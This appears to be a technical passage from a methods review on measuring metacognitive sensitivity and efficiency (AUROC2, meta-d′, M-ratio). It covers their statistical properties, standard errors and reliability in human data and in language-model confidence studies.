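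An ideal observer's meta-d′ equals d′, so it also rises as the task gets easier, and fitting meta-d′ does not by itself remove the dependence on d′. For unbiased observers who use the confidence scale in the same way for both answers, the table converts between the two scores, so an AUROC2 of 0.73 corresponds to a meta-d′ of 1.5.

The values in the table are upper limits only if confidence depends on the same evidence as the answer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* points out that a participant may gather more information between answering and rating. Barrett and colleagues give the example of someone who has to answer quickly but can take longer to rate their confidence. Such a participant's AUROC2 can exceed the ideal value for their d′.

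### Response bias

AUROC2 also depends on the criterion. Maniscalco and Lau write that d′ and c "jointly determine" how well correct and wrong trials can be told apart for each answer. The pair count for the unbiased observer extends to any criterion. Let H be the type 1 hit rate, F the type 1 false-alarm rate, and A("right") and A("left") the AUROC2 calculated within each answer. Then

type 1 area = H(1 − F) + H × F × A("right") + (1 − H)(1 − F) × A("left")

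The first term covers pairs in which both answers are correct. The second covers pairs in which the observer answered "right" to both patches, and the third covers pairs in which the observer answered "left" to both. Pairs with two wrong answers add nothing.

This identity doesn't require normal distributions. It holds for any set of ratings if the researcher computes the type 1 area by ordering all trials from the most confident "left" to the most confident "right" and counting ties as half. If confidence contains extra noise, that area falls below Φ(d′/√2). Clifford and colleagues proposed measuring metacognition by comparing the ordinary type 1 curve with curves rebuilt from confidence ratings in this way. Barrett and colleagues object that the gap between the curves depends on response bias as well as insight.

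For an ideal observer, the type 1 area depends only on d′ and stays fixed when the criterion moves. H and F do change, so the areas within the two answers must change too. Their average, weighted by the number of pairs, is

[type 1 area − H(1 − F)] / [H × F + (1 − H)(1 − F)]

With d′ at 1 and the criterion moving towards fewer "right" answers, the result is:

| Criterion c | H | F | Share of correct answers | Average AUROC2 within answers |
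|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Here AUROC2 rises while accuracy falls. An observer who almost always answers "left" is wrong about nearly every right-tilted patch, even those that look clearly right-tilted. The observer can easily detect the errors on those clear patches because the evidence against the answer is strong. In the limit where the observer always answers "left", every answer to a left-tilted patch is correct and every answer to a right-tilted patch is wrong, so telling correct answers from errors is the same task as telling left-tilted patches from right-tilted ones. AUROC2 then equals the type 1 area, 0.76.

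AUROC2 pooled across all trials also includes pairs with different answers, such as a correct "left" and a wrong "right", and the result for these pairs depends on how the observer matches confidence across the two answers. With d′ at 1 and c at 0.5, the pooled AUROC2 is 0.69 if confidence follows the probability of being correct, and 0.65 if it follows the distance of x from the criterion. Without bias, it is 0.66 under either rule. Both observers use all the evidence and have a meta-d′ of 1, so a moderate bias can raise or lower the pooled score. The change is small compared with the 0.07 increase from raising d′ from 1 to 1.5.

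Galvin and colleagues proved that AUROC2 depends on both d′ and the criterion. Their proof assumes that confidence follows the likelihood ratio of being correct to being wrong, which produces a single type 2 curve for each criterion. Once the spread of the evidence and the response bias are fixed, d′ alone determines that curve. Moving the criterion while d′ stays fixed also changes the curve. According to Barrett and colleagues, Galvin and colleagues found that the area under the curve varies considerably with the criterion alone, even with perfect metacognition. Fleming and Lau report that experiments by Higham and colleagues supported these conclusions.

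Barrett and colleagues also checked the effect of the criterion by drawing the best possible type 2 curve. The observer can set a separate confidence threshold for each answer, so many pairs of thresholds give the same type 2 false-alarm rate. For each false-alarm rate, they found the pair with the highest type 2 hit rate. With d′ at 1 and the criterion midway between the bell curves, the best type 2 curve was below the type 1 curve. With the criterion 2.5 standard deviations above the midpoint, the two curves almost coincided. This agrees with the type 2 areas calculated above, which were 0.66 at the midpoint and 0.76 with the shifted criterion, compared with a type 1 area of 0.76.

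They also set a standard for judging such measures. If answers and confidence both follow the standard model, a good measure of metacognitive sensitivity should depend only on d′, because d′ is the amount of information available for the rating. AUROC2 should therefore rise with d′, but it fails the standard because it also changes with the criterion. Meta-d′ meets the standard. A measure of efficiency, however, should stay the same when d′ changes, and both AUROC2 and meta-d′ (before it is divided by d′) change with d′.

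### The claim that AUROC2 is "insensitive to d′"

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, describes AUROC2 as rank-based, non-parametric and "insensitive to d′". AUROC2 is calculated without using d′, but its value still depends on d′. *HMeta-d* also calls AUROC2 a useful non-parametric measure, but adds that type 1 performance affects it. Guggenmos describes AUROC2 as insensitive to metacognitive bias rather than to d′.

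The claim came from comparing two versions of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one that stored the model's numbers with 16 bits each and one that used a compressed format of lower precision. Both answered the same 3,000 trivia questions in four subject areas. The ranking of the areas by M-ratio changed completely between the versions, while the ranking by AUROC2 stayed the same.

| Subject area | d′, compressed | d′, 16-bit | AUROC2, compressed | AUROC2, 16-bit |
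|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.365 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.643 |
| Geography | 0.410 | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| History | 0.675 | 0.722 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Arts | 0.891 | 0.559 | 0.710 | 0.680 |

AUROC2 and d′ both rose in science, geography and history and both fell in arts, so the stable order of the areas does not show that AUROC2 is insensitive to d′. In the compressed version, the two measures also ranked the four areas in the same order.

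These numbers do not measure how AUROC2 truly depends on d′ either. The questions were open-ended, and the study calculated d′ from correctness and confidence, an approach that Cacioli later withdrew. A d′ calculated this way measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, so it should move with AUROC2. The study supports the narrower conclusion that AUROC2 avoids the division that made the M-ratio order change. Testing whether AUROC2 is sensitive to type 1 d′ requires tasks that have a type 1 d′. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* used two-choice tasks and found that AUROC2 and d′ rose closely together.

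### When the dependence is harmless

If two people have the same d′ and the same response bias, a difference in their AUROC2 can't be explained by either of those factors. Experimenters rely on this when they adjust difficulty to equalise performance, but matching the percentage of correct answers is not always enough. An unbiased observer with d′ = 1 is correct on 69% of trials, and so is an observer with d′ = 2 who answers "right" only when x exceeds 1.25. If both have perfect insight, AUROC2 calculated within each answer and then averaged is 0.66 for the first observer and 0.88 for the second. Experimenters should therefore check hit and false-alarm rates as well as accuracy.

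Task performance is also matched when a researcher compares two confidence signals for the same set of answers, such as a language model's stated confidence and its token probabilities. d′ and the criterion are then the same for both signals, so if one has a higher AUROC2, it ranks the answers better, and task performance cannot explain the difference.

The dependence does not matter either to someone who only wants to catch errors. A user who rechecks the least confident answers benefits from a high AUROC2 whether it comes from good insight or from easy questions. Cacioli measured this benefit by keeping only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence. The results for three of the four models were:

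| Model | AUROC2 | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the most confident half | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.847 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.833 | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.760 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 |

The four models ranked in the same order by gain as by AUROC2, but in a different order by final accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Base gained the most but finished last of the three in accuracy because it started with far fewer correct answers. A user choosing between models therefore needs to know their accuracy as well as their AUROC2.

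An AUROC2 measured on one set of questions may also be a poor predictor of AUROC2 on another. If a model has an AUROC2 of 0.80 on an easy two-choice test, it will probably have a lower one on a harder test, even if its confidence uses the available evidence equally well. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* therefore advises caution in any comparison where task performance or response bias varies and meta-d′ is not applicable.

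## Why dividing by d′ makes efficiency scores unstable

The M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′ to adjust for task performance. Both values are estimated from a limited number of trials, and the errors in both carry over into the ratio. The closer d′ is to zero, the larger the error in the ratio.

### How errors combine in a ratio

Suppose an observer's true d′ and true meta-d′ are both 0.4, so the true M-ratio is 1. If an experiment estimates meta-d′ exactly but measures d′ as 0.3, the M-ratio is 1.33. If it measures d′ as 0.1, the M-ratio is 4, and if it measures d′ as −0.1, the M-ratio is −4. An error of 0.1 matters much less when both true values are 2, because a measured d′ of 1.9 still gives an M-ratio of 1.05.

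The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over many repetitions of the experiment. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, gives the usual approximation for the standard error (SE) of a ratio. If the errors in meta-d′ and d′ are independent, it becomes

SE(M-ratio) ≈ M-ratio × √[(SE(meta-d′)/meta-d′)² + (SE(d′)/d′)²]

Each term under the root is a squared relative error, so a small d′ makes the result large even when the standard error of d′ is modest. It is reasonable to assume that the estimates of d′ and meta-d′ are independent for an unbiased observer, because d′ depends only on the answers and meta-d′ is fitted to the ratings conditional on those answers.

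The approximation works only when d′ is clearly different from zero. In Franz's simulations, it was accurate as long as the standard error of the denominator was less than a third of the denominator. If the denominator is normally distributed, the ratio has no true mean or variance, because values near zero are common enough to produce enormous ratios. If the numerator and denominator are independent and both normally distributed around zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more informative than a single ratio.

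Franz recommends calculating confidence intervals for ratios with Fieller's 1940 method. The intervals can be lopsided, and they become unbounded when the data are compatible with a denominator of zero. Franz considers this the right result because the ratio could then be arbitrarily large.

### An ideal observer with 600 trials

We can apply the formula to an unbiased ideal observer who judges 300 left-tilted and 300 right-tilted patches, once with a d′ of 0.4 and once with a d′ of 2. The true M-ratio is 1 both times.

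For the standard error of d′, Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, describe an approximation by Gourevitch and Galanter:

SE(d′)² ≈ H(1 − H)/[n × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[n × φ(z(F))²]

Here n is the number of patches of each kind, H and F are the type 1 hit and false-alarm rates, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. When d′ is 0.4, H is 0.58 and F is 0.42, which gives a standard error of 0.10. When d′ is 2, the standard error is 0.12. Suero and colleagues found that the formula can greatly overestimate the standard error in experiments with 20 to 80 trials of each kind. With 300 trials of each kind and no extreme rates, the formula should be close.

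Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error for the area under an ROC curve. They wrote for radiologists who rate scans of diseased and healthy patients. For AUROC2, correct answers take the place of the diseased patients and wrong answers the place of the healthy ones:

SE(AUROC2)² = [A(1 − A) + (n_C − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n_W − 1)(Q2 − A²)] / (n_C × n_W)

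A is AUROC2, and n_C and n_W are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. Q1 is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers both have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Q2 is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than both of two randomly chosen wrong ones. A researcher can calculate Q1 and Q2 from the ratings or use the approximations Q1 = A/(2 − A) and Q2 = 2A²/(1 + A). The approximations assume exponential distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that normal and other distributions give nearly the same standard error.

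The standard error of meta-d′ then follows from the relation between AUROC2 and d′ for an ideal observer. Near d′ = 0.4, AUROC2 rises by about 0.016 for each 0.1 increase in d′, so an error of 0.023 in AUROC2 corresponds to one of about 0.14 in meta-d′.

| Approximate values for 600 trials | d′ = 0.4 | d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong answers | 348 and 252 | 505 and 95 |
| Standard error of d′ | 0.10 | 0.12 |
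| AUROC2 ± standard error | 0.57 ± 0.02 | 0.80 ± 0.02 |
| Standard error of meta-d′ | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| M-ratio ± standard error | 1 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0.1 |
| 95% interval for M-ratio, Fieller's method | 0.28 to 2.40 | 0.81 to 1.22 |

The standard error of d′ is slightly smaller in the harder task, but it is 26% of d′ when d′ is 0.4 and only 6% when d′ is 2. For meta-d′ the relative errors are 36% and 8%, so the numerator of the M-ratio (meta-d′) contributes more of the error than the denominator (d′). Even if the researcher knew d′ exactly, the M-ratio at d′ = 0.4 would be uncertain by almost 0.4.

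Estimates of the ratio are much worse with fewer trials. At d′ = 0.4, Fieller's interval becomes unbounded once the number of trials falls to about 150. At the same d′ with 100 trials, the standard errors of d′ and meta-d′ are about 0.25 and 0.35. Even with an ideal observer, about one in 18 experiments would then give a negative d′, and about one in eight would give a negative meta-d′.

Negative values also make the M-ratio hard to interpret. If meta-d′ is −0.2, the M-ratio is −0.5 when d′ is 0.4 and −0.1 when d′ is 2, so the score improves as the gap between d′ and meta-d′ widens. If d′ and meta-d′ are both negative, the M-ratio is positive.

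### What the smaller error of AUROC2 means

AUROC2 has a standard error of about 0.02 in both tasks and always lies between 0 and 1. It is therefore far steadier than the M-ratio on a hard task, but that does not make it more informative about insight. At d′ = 0.4, even an ideal observer's AUROC2 is only 0.07 above chance. A standard error of 0.023 is about 36% of that distance, the same as the relative error of meta-d′.

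Suppose one participant is ideal, another has an M-ratio of 0.5, and each completes 600 trials. At d′ = 0.4, their true AUROC2 values are about 0.57 and 0.53, a gap no larger than the standard error of the difference. At d′ = 2, the values are 0.80 and 0.66, a gap of about four standard errors. A researcher who switches from the M-ratio to AUROC2 on a hard task therefore avoids absurd values but still can't tell these two participants apart.

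### Extreme values in human data

Guggenmos examined how often such problems occur in the Confidence Database, a public collection that then held 145 studies. The analysis included only tasks with two possible answers. For most purposes Guggenmos also required at least 400 trials per person and a d′ above 0.5, which reduced the sample from 6,912 people to 1,757.

These requirements exclude the participants for whom dividing by d′ is least reliable. Even so, 2.4% of the remaining participants had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the shares were 4% and 10%. The distributions of AUROC2 and meta-d′ were fairly symmetric and close to a bell curve. Some M-ratios above 1 may be real, because people can continue to process evidence after they answer, but this seems unlikely to explain why high ratios were more common in studies with fewer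 trials.

Extreme values also affect comparisons between groups. Researchers usually calculate an M-ratio for each participant and then compare the group averages. Franz calls this the index method and warns against it when individual denominators can be close to zero, because a few huge ratios can dominate the average. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2023) tested such group comparisons in *Evaluating false positive rates of standard and hierarchical measures of metacognitive accuracy*. They resampled participants and trials from 46 datasets in the Confidence Database to build 5,000 artificial experiments, each with no true difference between its two groups.

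A standard test should falsely report a difference in about 5% of such experiments. The rate was adequate with AUROC2 and below 5% with the M-ratio, so unstable ratios did not produce extra false discoveries in these data. But they probably make real differences harder to detect, because outliers inflate the spread within each group.

### Reliability

A score meant to describe a person should be similar when the same person is tested again. Guggenmos measured this test–retest reliability, first in simulations, as the correlation between participants' scores in two sessions. Each simulation had 100 participants, who differed in how much noise affected their confidence.

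| Correct answers | Trials per session | Reliability of the M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 400–600 | about 0.4 |
| 60% | about 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 400–600 | about 0.8 |

Task performance had a reliability close to 1 with only 250 trials. The difference between the results at 60% and 80% correct matches the worked example, in which the same number of trials gave a much larger error at low d′. The simulated participants' confidence ranged from ideal to completely random. Real participants probably differ less from one another, in which case the same measurement error would lower the correlation further.

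For the human data, Guggenmos correlated scores from odd- and even-numbered trials. The correlation was at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials in each half, about 0.7 with 400–600, and 0.85 with 600–800. With fewer than 400, a participant's score in one half was, on average, no closer to their score in the other half than to the average of all participants. Because both halves came from the same experiment, these figures don't account for changes in a person from one day to another. Rahnev later found lower reliability for normalised scores, below 0.5 even with 400 trials, and cautioned that raw scores such as AUROC2 may look more reliable only because d′ is reliable.

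The M-ratio was also more reliable in studies where participants gave their answer and confidence in a single response (average reliability 0.83) than in studies where they rated confidence afterwards (0.51). Other differences between the studies' tasks may explain part of this gap, although the association remained after Guggenmos adjusted for the number of trials, d′ and several other factors.

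Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and a difficulty at which people get about 80% right.

### Remaining dependence on d′

More trials make the M-ratio more stable by reducing random error, but they do not remove its systematic dependence on d′. Guggenmos simulated observers who each completed 10,000 trials and whose reported confidence was a noisy version of their true probability of being right. Without noise the M-ratio stayed at 1, and with completely random ratings it stayed at 0. With moderate noise, it rose from near zero when d′ was near zero to a peak around d′ = 2, then declined slightly.

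If chance makes a participant's measured d′ too high, the same error makes the M-ratio too low, and the two will appear negatively related even if they are not. Guggenmos avoided this by calculating d′ from one half of each participant's trials and the M-ratio from the other. In human data, the M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each increase of 1 in d′, with a standard error of 0.03. The difference score, meta-d′ − d′, fell by 0.17, and Guggenmos advises against using it as a measure of efficiency.

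A slope of 0.08 is small compared with the random error in one participant's M-ratio. But in a study of thousands of people, the random errors average out and the slope remains, so a difference in d′ between groups could look like a difference in insight. The slope could also reflect a real relation between skill and insight. Guggenmos accepts this but argues that anyone who claims M-ratio is independent of d′ has to prove it.

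### Attempts to stabilise the M-ratio

Guggenmos tested four ways of dealing with extreme values, including exclusion, bounding and a logarithmic transform. Exclusion removed participants whose M-ratio was below 0 or above 1.6, limits that are symmetric around the typical value of 0.8. Bounding kept those participants but moved their scores to the nearest limit, so −4 became 0 and 4 became 1.6. For the logarithmic transform, every value below 0.1 was first raised to 0.1.

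The fourth option, hierarchical estimation, fits all participants together. *HMeta-d* assumes that the logarithms of their M-ratios come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. The fewer or noisier a participant's trials, the more their estimate depends on the group average rather than their own ratings. On the logarithmic scale, doubling and halving efficiency are changes of equal size, and M-ratios cannot be negative. The method can also handle ratings that never occur, such as high confidence in a wrong answer, without adding artificial counts to the data. By default, however, it treats each participant's d′ as fixed, so its uncertainty estimates leave out the error in d′, the denominator of the M-ratio, unless the user chooses to estimate d′ jointly.

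| Version of the M-ratio | Change per unit of d′ ± standard error | Effect on reliability in human data |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −0.08 ± 0.03 | – |
| Extreme values excluded | −0.08 ± 0.04 | Slightly lower |
| Bounded | −0.07 ± 0.04 | Correlation about the same, slightly smaller absolute errors |
| Logarithm | 0.01 ± 0.02 (on the logarithmic scale) | Correlation about the same, slightly smaller absolute errors |
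| Hierarchical | −0.19 ± 0.05 | Correlation about the same |

In the simulations, bounding improved the correlation between sessions, especially on hard tasks with few trials. Hierarchical estimation did about as well, and clearly better when accuracy was high and trials were few. The benefit was much smaller in the human data and disappeared with 600 trials or more, which is consistent with most extreme values coming from too little data. Bounding keeps one participant's extreme score from distorting a group average, but it can't recover that participant's true efficiency.

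Only the logarithm seemed to remove the dependence on d′, although a weak negative rank correlation of −0.07 remained when Guggenmos pooled participants from all studies. Guggenmos advises against the logarithm because it produces a long tail of low values, and recommends bounding for studies with fewer than 600 trials. In Rausch and Zehetleitner's artificial experiments, however, the logarithm brought the false-positive rate of the M-ratio to an adequate level, so a skewed distribution may be tolerable when the aim is to compare groups.

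Hierarchical estimation has its own risks. Each participant's score depends on the other participants in the fitted group, so scores from separately fitted studies are not comparable. Rausch and Zehetleitner also found too many false positives when they fitted two groups with independent priors (the assumptions about likely values that a Bayesian method starts from). The false positive rate was acceptable when they instead placed a prior on the difference between the groups.

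### When AUROC2 has too few errors to work with

AUROC2 has a weakness at the other end of the difficulty range. Every pair in the count contains a wrong answer, so a participant who makes few errors contributes the same few wrong answers to all the pairs. For an AUROC2 of 0.80 and 600 trials, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives these standard errors:

| Wrong answers, out of 600 | Standard error of AUROC2 |
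|---|---|
| 95 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.08 |

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* illustrates the problem. In its test, five OpenAI models judged whether short case descriptions pointed to an Alzheimer-type disorder or to cognitive impairment caused by depression. The 108 scored trials came from 36 cases, each presented with three versions of the prompt.

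| Model | Wrong answers | AUROC2 | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 31 | 0.644 | 0.06 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 6 | 0.873 | 0.05 |
| gpt-5 | 6 | 0.919 | 0.04 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 4 | 0.786 | 0.09 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0 | undefined | – |

The standard errors, again from the Hanley–McNeil formula, are probably too small because three versions of one case are not independent trials. For gpt-4.1-mini, each wrong answer appears in a quarter of all pairs, so changing the confidence rating on one of them could move AUROC2 by as much as 0.25. The model's score is about as precise as one from 20 separate comparisons between a right and a wrong answer. Hanley and McNeil also warn that estimates near 1 have a skewed distribution, so the usual symmetric interval is unreliable when fewer than about five misranked comparisons are expected, as is the case for this model, with about four.

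The data therefore don't support a ranking of the four models with a defined score, although gpt-5-nano probably does worse than gpt-5.

Dividing by d′ can make the score unstable even when d′ is high. In an exploratory analysis of gpt-4.1-nano, the same study reports a d′ of 3.46, a meta-d′ of 1.07 and an M-ratio of 0.31. The model made seven errors, all of them Alzheimer-type cases that it attributed to depression. The false-alarm rate was therefore zero, so computing d′ required a standard correction that adds half a false alarm. One real false alarm would have lowered d′ to about 3.0.

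Meta-d′ is even less certain, because the model gave no wrong "Alzheimer-type" answers whose confidence could be compared with that of the right ones. An unbiased ideal observer would need a d′ of 2.7 to match the model's AUROC2 of about 0.87, whereas a meta-d′ of 1.07 corresponds to an AUROC2 of only 0.67. The model's response bias may explain part of this disagreement, but seven errors are too few to tell which score is more accurate.

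Larger tests reduce the problem. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) calculated AUROC for six models from about 1,273 answers each, using the probability each model gave to its chosen option. The 95% intervals extended only 0.02 to 0.03 on either side of the estimate. This was precise enough to separate the best model (0.901) from the weakest (0.784), but not from the second best (0.895).

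## How the measures compare on human data

Rahnev (2025) ran the same tests on 17 scores to find out how much their theoretical weaknesses matter with real participants. Five are raw scores: AUROC2, meta-d′, gamma, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between confidence and correctness, and the difference between average confidence on correct and on wrong answers. Ten more adjust each raw score for task performance, either by dividing it by the value that signal detection theory predicts or by subtracting that value. These include the M-ratio and the difference score meta-d′ − d′. The last two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, are parameters of models of how confidence arises.

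The data came from six experiments in the Confidence Database. In each one, people chose between two answers about something they saw, such as which way a patch tilted or which square contained more dots.

| Dataset | People | Trials per person | Confidence scale | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddara | 70 | 3,000 over six days | 4 levels | Precision, metacognitive bias, reliability |
| Maniscalco | 22 | 1,000 | 4 levels | Precision, metacognitive bias, reliability within a dataset |
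| Shekhar | 20 | 2,800 | Continuous, grouped into 6 levels | Task performance, metacognitive bias, reliability within a dataset |
| Rouault 1 | 466 | 210 | 11 levels, reduced to 6 | Task performance |
| Rouault 2 | 484 | 210 | 6 levels | Task performance |
| Locke | 10 | 4,900 | 2 levels | Response bias |

Rahnev excluded 58 people who got under 60% or over 95% of answers right, or who gave the same answer or the same rating on more than 85% of trials. An unbiased observer who is right 60% of the time has a d′ of about 0.5, so the comparison mostly avoids the range where the M-ratio is least stable.

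| Test | AUROC2 | M-ratio | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.54 | 0.61 | High |
| Effect of task performance (Cohen's d) | 2.29 | −0.18 | Zero |
| Effect of metacognitive bias (Cohen's d) | 0.51 | 0.27 | Zero |
| Correlation with response bias | 0.18 | 0.07 | Zero |
| Split-half reliability, 100 trials | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Test–retest reliability, 400 trials | 0.73 | 0.42 | 1 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

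### Validity and precision

A metacognition score should fall when confidence becomes less informative. To check this, Rahnev went through blocks of trials in order, lowering the confidence rating by one point for each correct answer and raising it by one for each wrong answer, until 2%, 4% or 6% of the trials had changed. Ratings already at the end of the scale stayed the same. In the earlier ten-answer example, lowering one correct answer's rating from 3 to 2 would reduce AUROC2 from 0.77 to 0.73.

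All 17 scores fell, so Rahnev considers all of them valid. In the Haddara data, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 as the damage increased. Passing this test is a modest standard, because a score can pass and still depend heavily on task difficulty.

The size of the fall also gives a measure of precision:

precision = average of (original score − score after damage) / standard deviation of the original scores across blocks

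A measure is precise if its score changes a lot when the ratings get worse and little otherwise. Rahnev averaged precision over three levels of damage to the ratings and over blocks of 50, 100, 200 and 400 trials. The average was 0.54 for AUROC2 and 0.61 for the M-ratio. It was about 0.60 across all measures except meta-uncertainty, which was much noisier at 0.34. No difference among the other 16 measures was statistically significant in both datasets.

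AUROC2 is therefore no more precise than the M-ratio on these tasks, although its standard error is a much smaller number.

### Task performance

One of the datasets, from Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, used three levels of contrast, at which people were right on 67%, 77% and 89% of trials. For an unbiased ideal observer, AUROC2 would rise from 0.64 at the lowest contrast to 0.85 at the highest. Rahnev compared people's scores at the lowest and highest contrasts in this dataset, and on the easier and harder halves of the trials in the two Rouault datasets.

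AUROC2 was higher on the easier trials in all three datasets, by 2.29 standard deviations on average. Meta-d′ rose by 2.47 and gamma by 2.95, so replacing AUROC2 with another raw score does not remove the effect of difficulty. The M-ratio fell by only 0.18, and the change was statistically significant in only one dataset. All five scores that divide by the expected value fell slightly on easier trials, so division overcorrects slightly. Subtraction overcorrects much more, with meta-d′ − d′ falling by 0.58.

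An earlier version of the study, *Measuring metacognition*, also used a dataset of 19 people and six difficulty levels, in which meta-d′ changed significantly but AUROC2 did not. The published version omits that dataset. Such a small exception is weak evidence against an effect that theory predicts and that appeared in almost a thousand people.

Cohen's d makes noisy measures look less dependent on performance than they are, because noise increases the standard deviation. Rahnev acknowledges this but points out that most of the measures were about equally precise. That reply is weaker for the Rouault datasets, where each half had only about 105 trials and the harder half had a lower d′. The M-ratio's true dependence on performance could therefore be somewhat larger than −0.18 suggests, but noise is unlikely to hide an effect as large as AUROC2's.

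These tests treat any effect of difficulty as a fault in the score. That is reasonable when only the picture changes, since there is little reason to think that higher contrast improves metacognition. However, if the experimenter adds a distracting second task to make the main one harder, metacognition itself might suffer, and a good score should then fall.

### Metacognitive bias

Fleming and Lau call AUROC2 bias-free in theory. Rahnev tested this with a method from *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2021), which reduces a four-level confidence scale to three levels in two ways. Merging the two lowest levels produces lower ratings overall, as if the person were cautious, and merging the two highest produces higher ratings. Both versions have the same answers and underlying evidence, so any difference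 between their scores comes from the use of the scale.

AUROC2 was on average 0.51 standard deviations higher in the version with higher ratings, and the difference was significant in two of the three datasets. The M-ratio was 0.27 higher, but this difference was not significant in any dataset. Gamma was 0.61 lower.

Coarse ratings can produce such a shift even when metacognition is perfect. Take an unbiased ideal observer with d′ = 2 whose confidence thresholds lie 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the criterion:

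| Version of the scale | Pairs of correct and wrong answers that tie | AUROC2 | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four levels | 20% | 0.78 | 1 |
| Two lowest levels merged | 39% | 0.74 | 1 |
| Two highest levels merged | 25% | 0.77 | 1 |

Most wrong answers have low ratings. Merging the two lowest levels puts 86% of the wrong answers and 41% of the correct ones at the same rating, which turns many correctly ranked pairs into ties. Merging the two highest levels affects few wrong answers, so it creates few ties. The M-ratio stays at 1 because the remaining points still lie on the ideal curve for d′ = 2.

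AUROC2 is therefore free of bias only when the scale is fine enough to trace the whole curve.

Shekhar and Rahnev reduced confidence to two levels, "high" and "low", and moved the boundary between them. In five datasets with four-level ratings and a new experiment with a continuous scale, AUROC2, meta-d′, the M-ratio and the Pearson correlation all fell as the boundary for "high" rose. Ties can't explain the fall in the M-ratio, because for the ideal observer above it would stay at 1 at all three boundaries, while AUROC2 would be 0.70, 0.73 and 0.66. Shekhar and Rahnev concluded that people place their higher confidence thresholds less consistently from trial to trial. They built a model in which this noise, measured by a parameter called meta-noise, grows with distance from the criterion.

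A finer scale would therefore remove the part of the shift that comes from ties, but not the part that comes from noisier high thresholds.

### Response bias

There is much less evidence on response bias. In the Locke data, ten people judged tilted patches under seven conditions, which varied how often each tilt appeared and how many points each correct answer earned. The conditions strongly changed which answer people preferred but did not significantly change any of the 17 scores. Correlations with the size of the bias were small, at 0.18 for AUROC2 and 0.07 for the M-ratio.

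This result is consistent with the proof by Galvin and colleagues that AUROC2 depends on the criterion, because a moderate bias changes an ideal observer's pooled score by only a few hundredths. A study of ten people using a two-level scale could easily miss such a small change. Shekhar and Rahnev cite a memory experiment by Higham and colleagues that did find an effect. Participants in that experiment had different numbers of response options for old and new words.

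### Reliability within one dataset

Precision and reliability are different properties. Precision concerns how much a score fluctuates for one person. Reliability also depends on how much people differ:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose a score has an error standard deviation of 0.1. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, reliability is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If people are more alike and that standard deviation is 0.05, reliability is only 0.2, although each person's score is just as precise. Researchers need precision to compare the same people under two conditions, but they need reliability to test whether people with better insight also have, say, fewer psychiatric symptoms.

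Rahnev first correlated scores from odd and even trials. With 100 trials in each half, the correlation was 0.89 for AUROC2, 0.85 for the M-ratio and at least 0.83 for every other measure. With 50 trials in each half, the average correlation was only 0.42. Rahnev therefore recommends at least 100 trials per person, and suggests that Guggenmos found lower reliability because many of the datasets in that study mixed different conditions.

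The increase from 0.42 to 0.86 is larger than doubling the number of trials should produce. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard rule for how reliability grows with test length, gives 2 × 0.42/(1 + 0.42) = 0.59. The high split-half figures may therefore overestimate reliability, and 100 trials is better treated as a minimum.

### Reliability from one day to another

Only the Haddara data allowed a comparison across days. On six days, 70 participants judged whether a display contained more X's or more O's. Rahnev used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each person gets the same score every day and falls if scores change, even if they all change by the same amount.

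The M-ratio's reliability was 0.16 with 50 trials per day, 0.23 with 100, 0.29 with 200 and 0.42 with 400. AUROC2's reliability was 0.73 with 400 trials per day. Of the 17 measures, only the five raw scores exceeded 0.5 at that number of trials.

Low reliability makes real relationships look weaker. If insight had a true correlation of 0.5 with a perfectly measured feature of the brain, the expected correlation using a score with a reliability of 0.42 would be about 0.5 × √0.42 = 0.32. A reliability of 0.73 would give 0.43. AUROC2's higher reliability does not by itself establish that it is the better measure of metacognition as a lasting trait.

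### Is the reliability borrowed from d′?

Rahnev argues against that conclusion. Task performance was also repeatable, with a reliability of 0.84 for d′ at 400 trials, and AUROC2 rises with d′. AUROC2 may therefore be repeatable because people's skill at the task is stable from day to day, whether or not their insight is.

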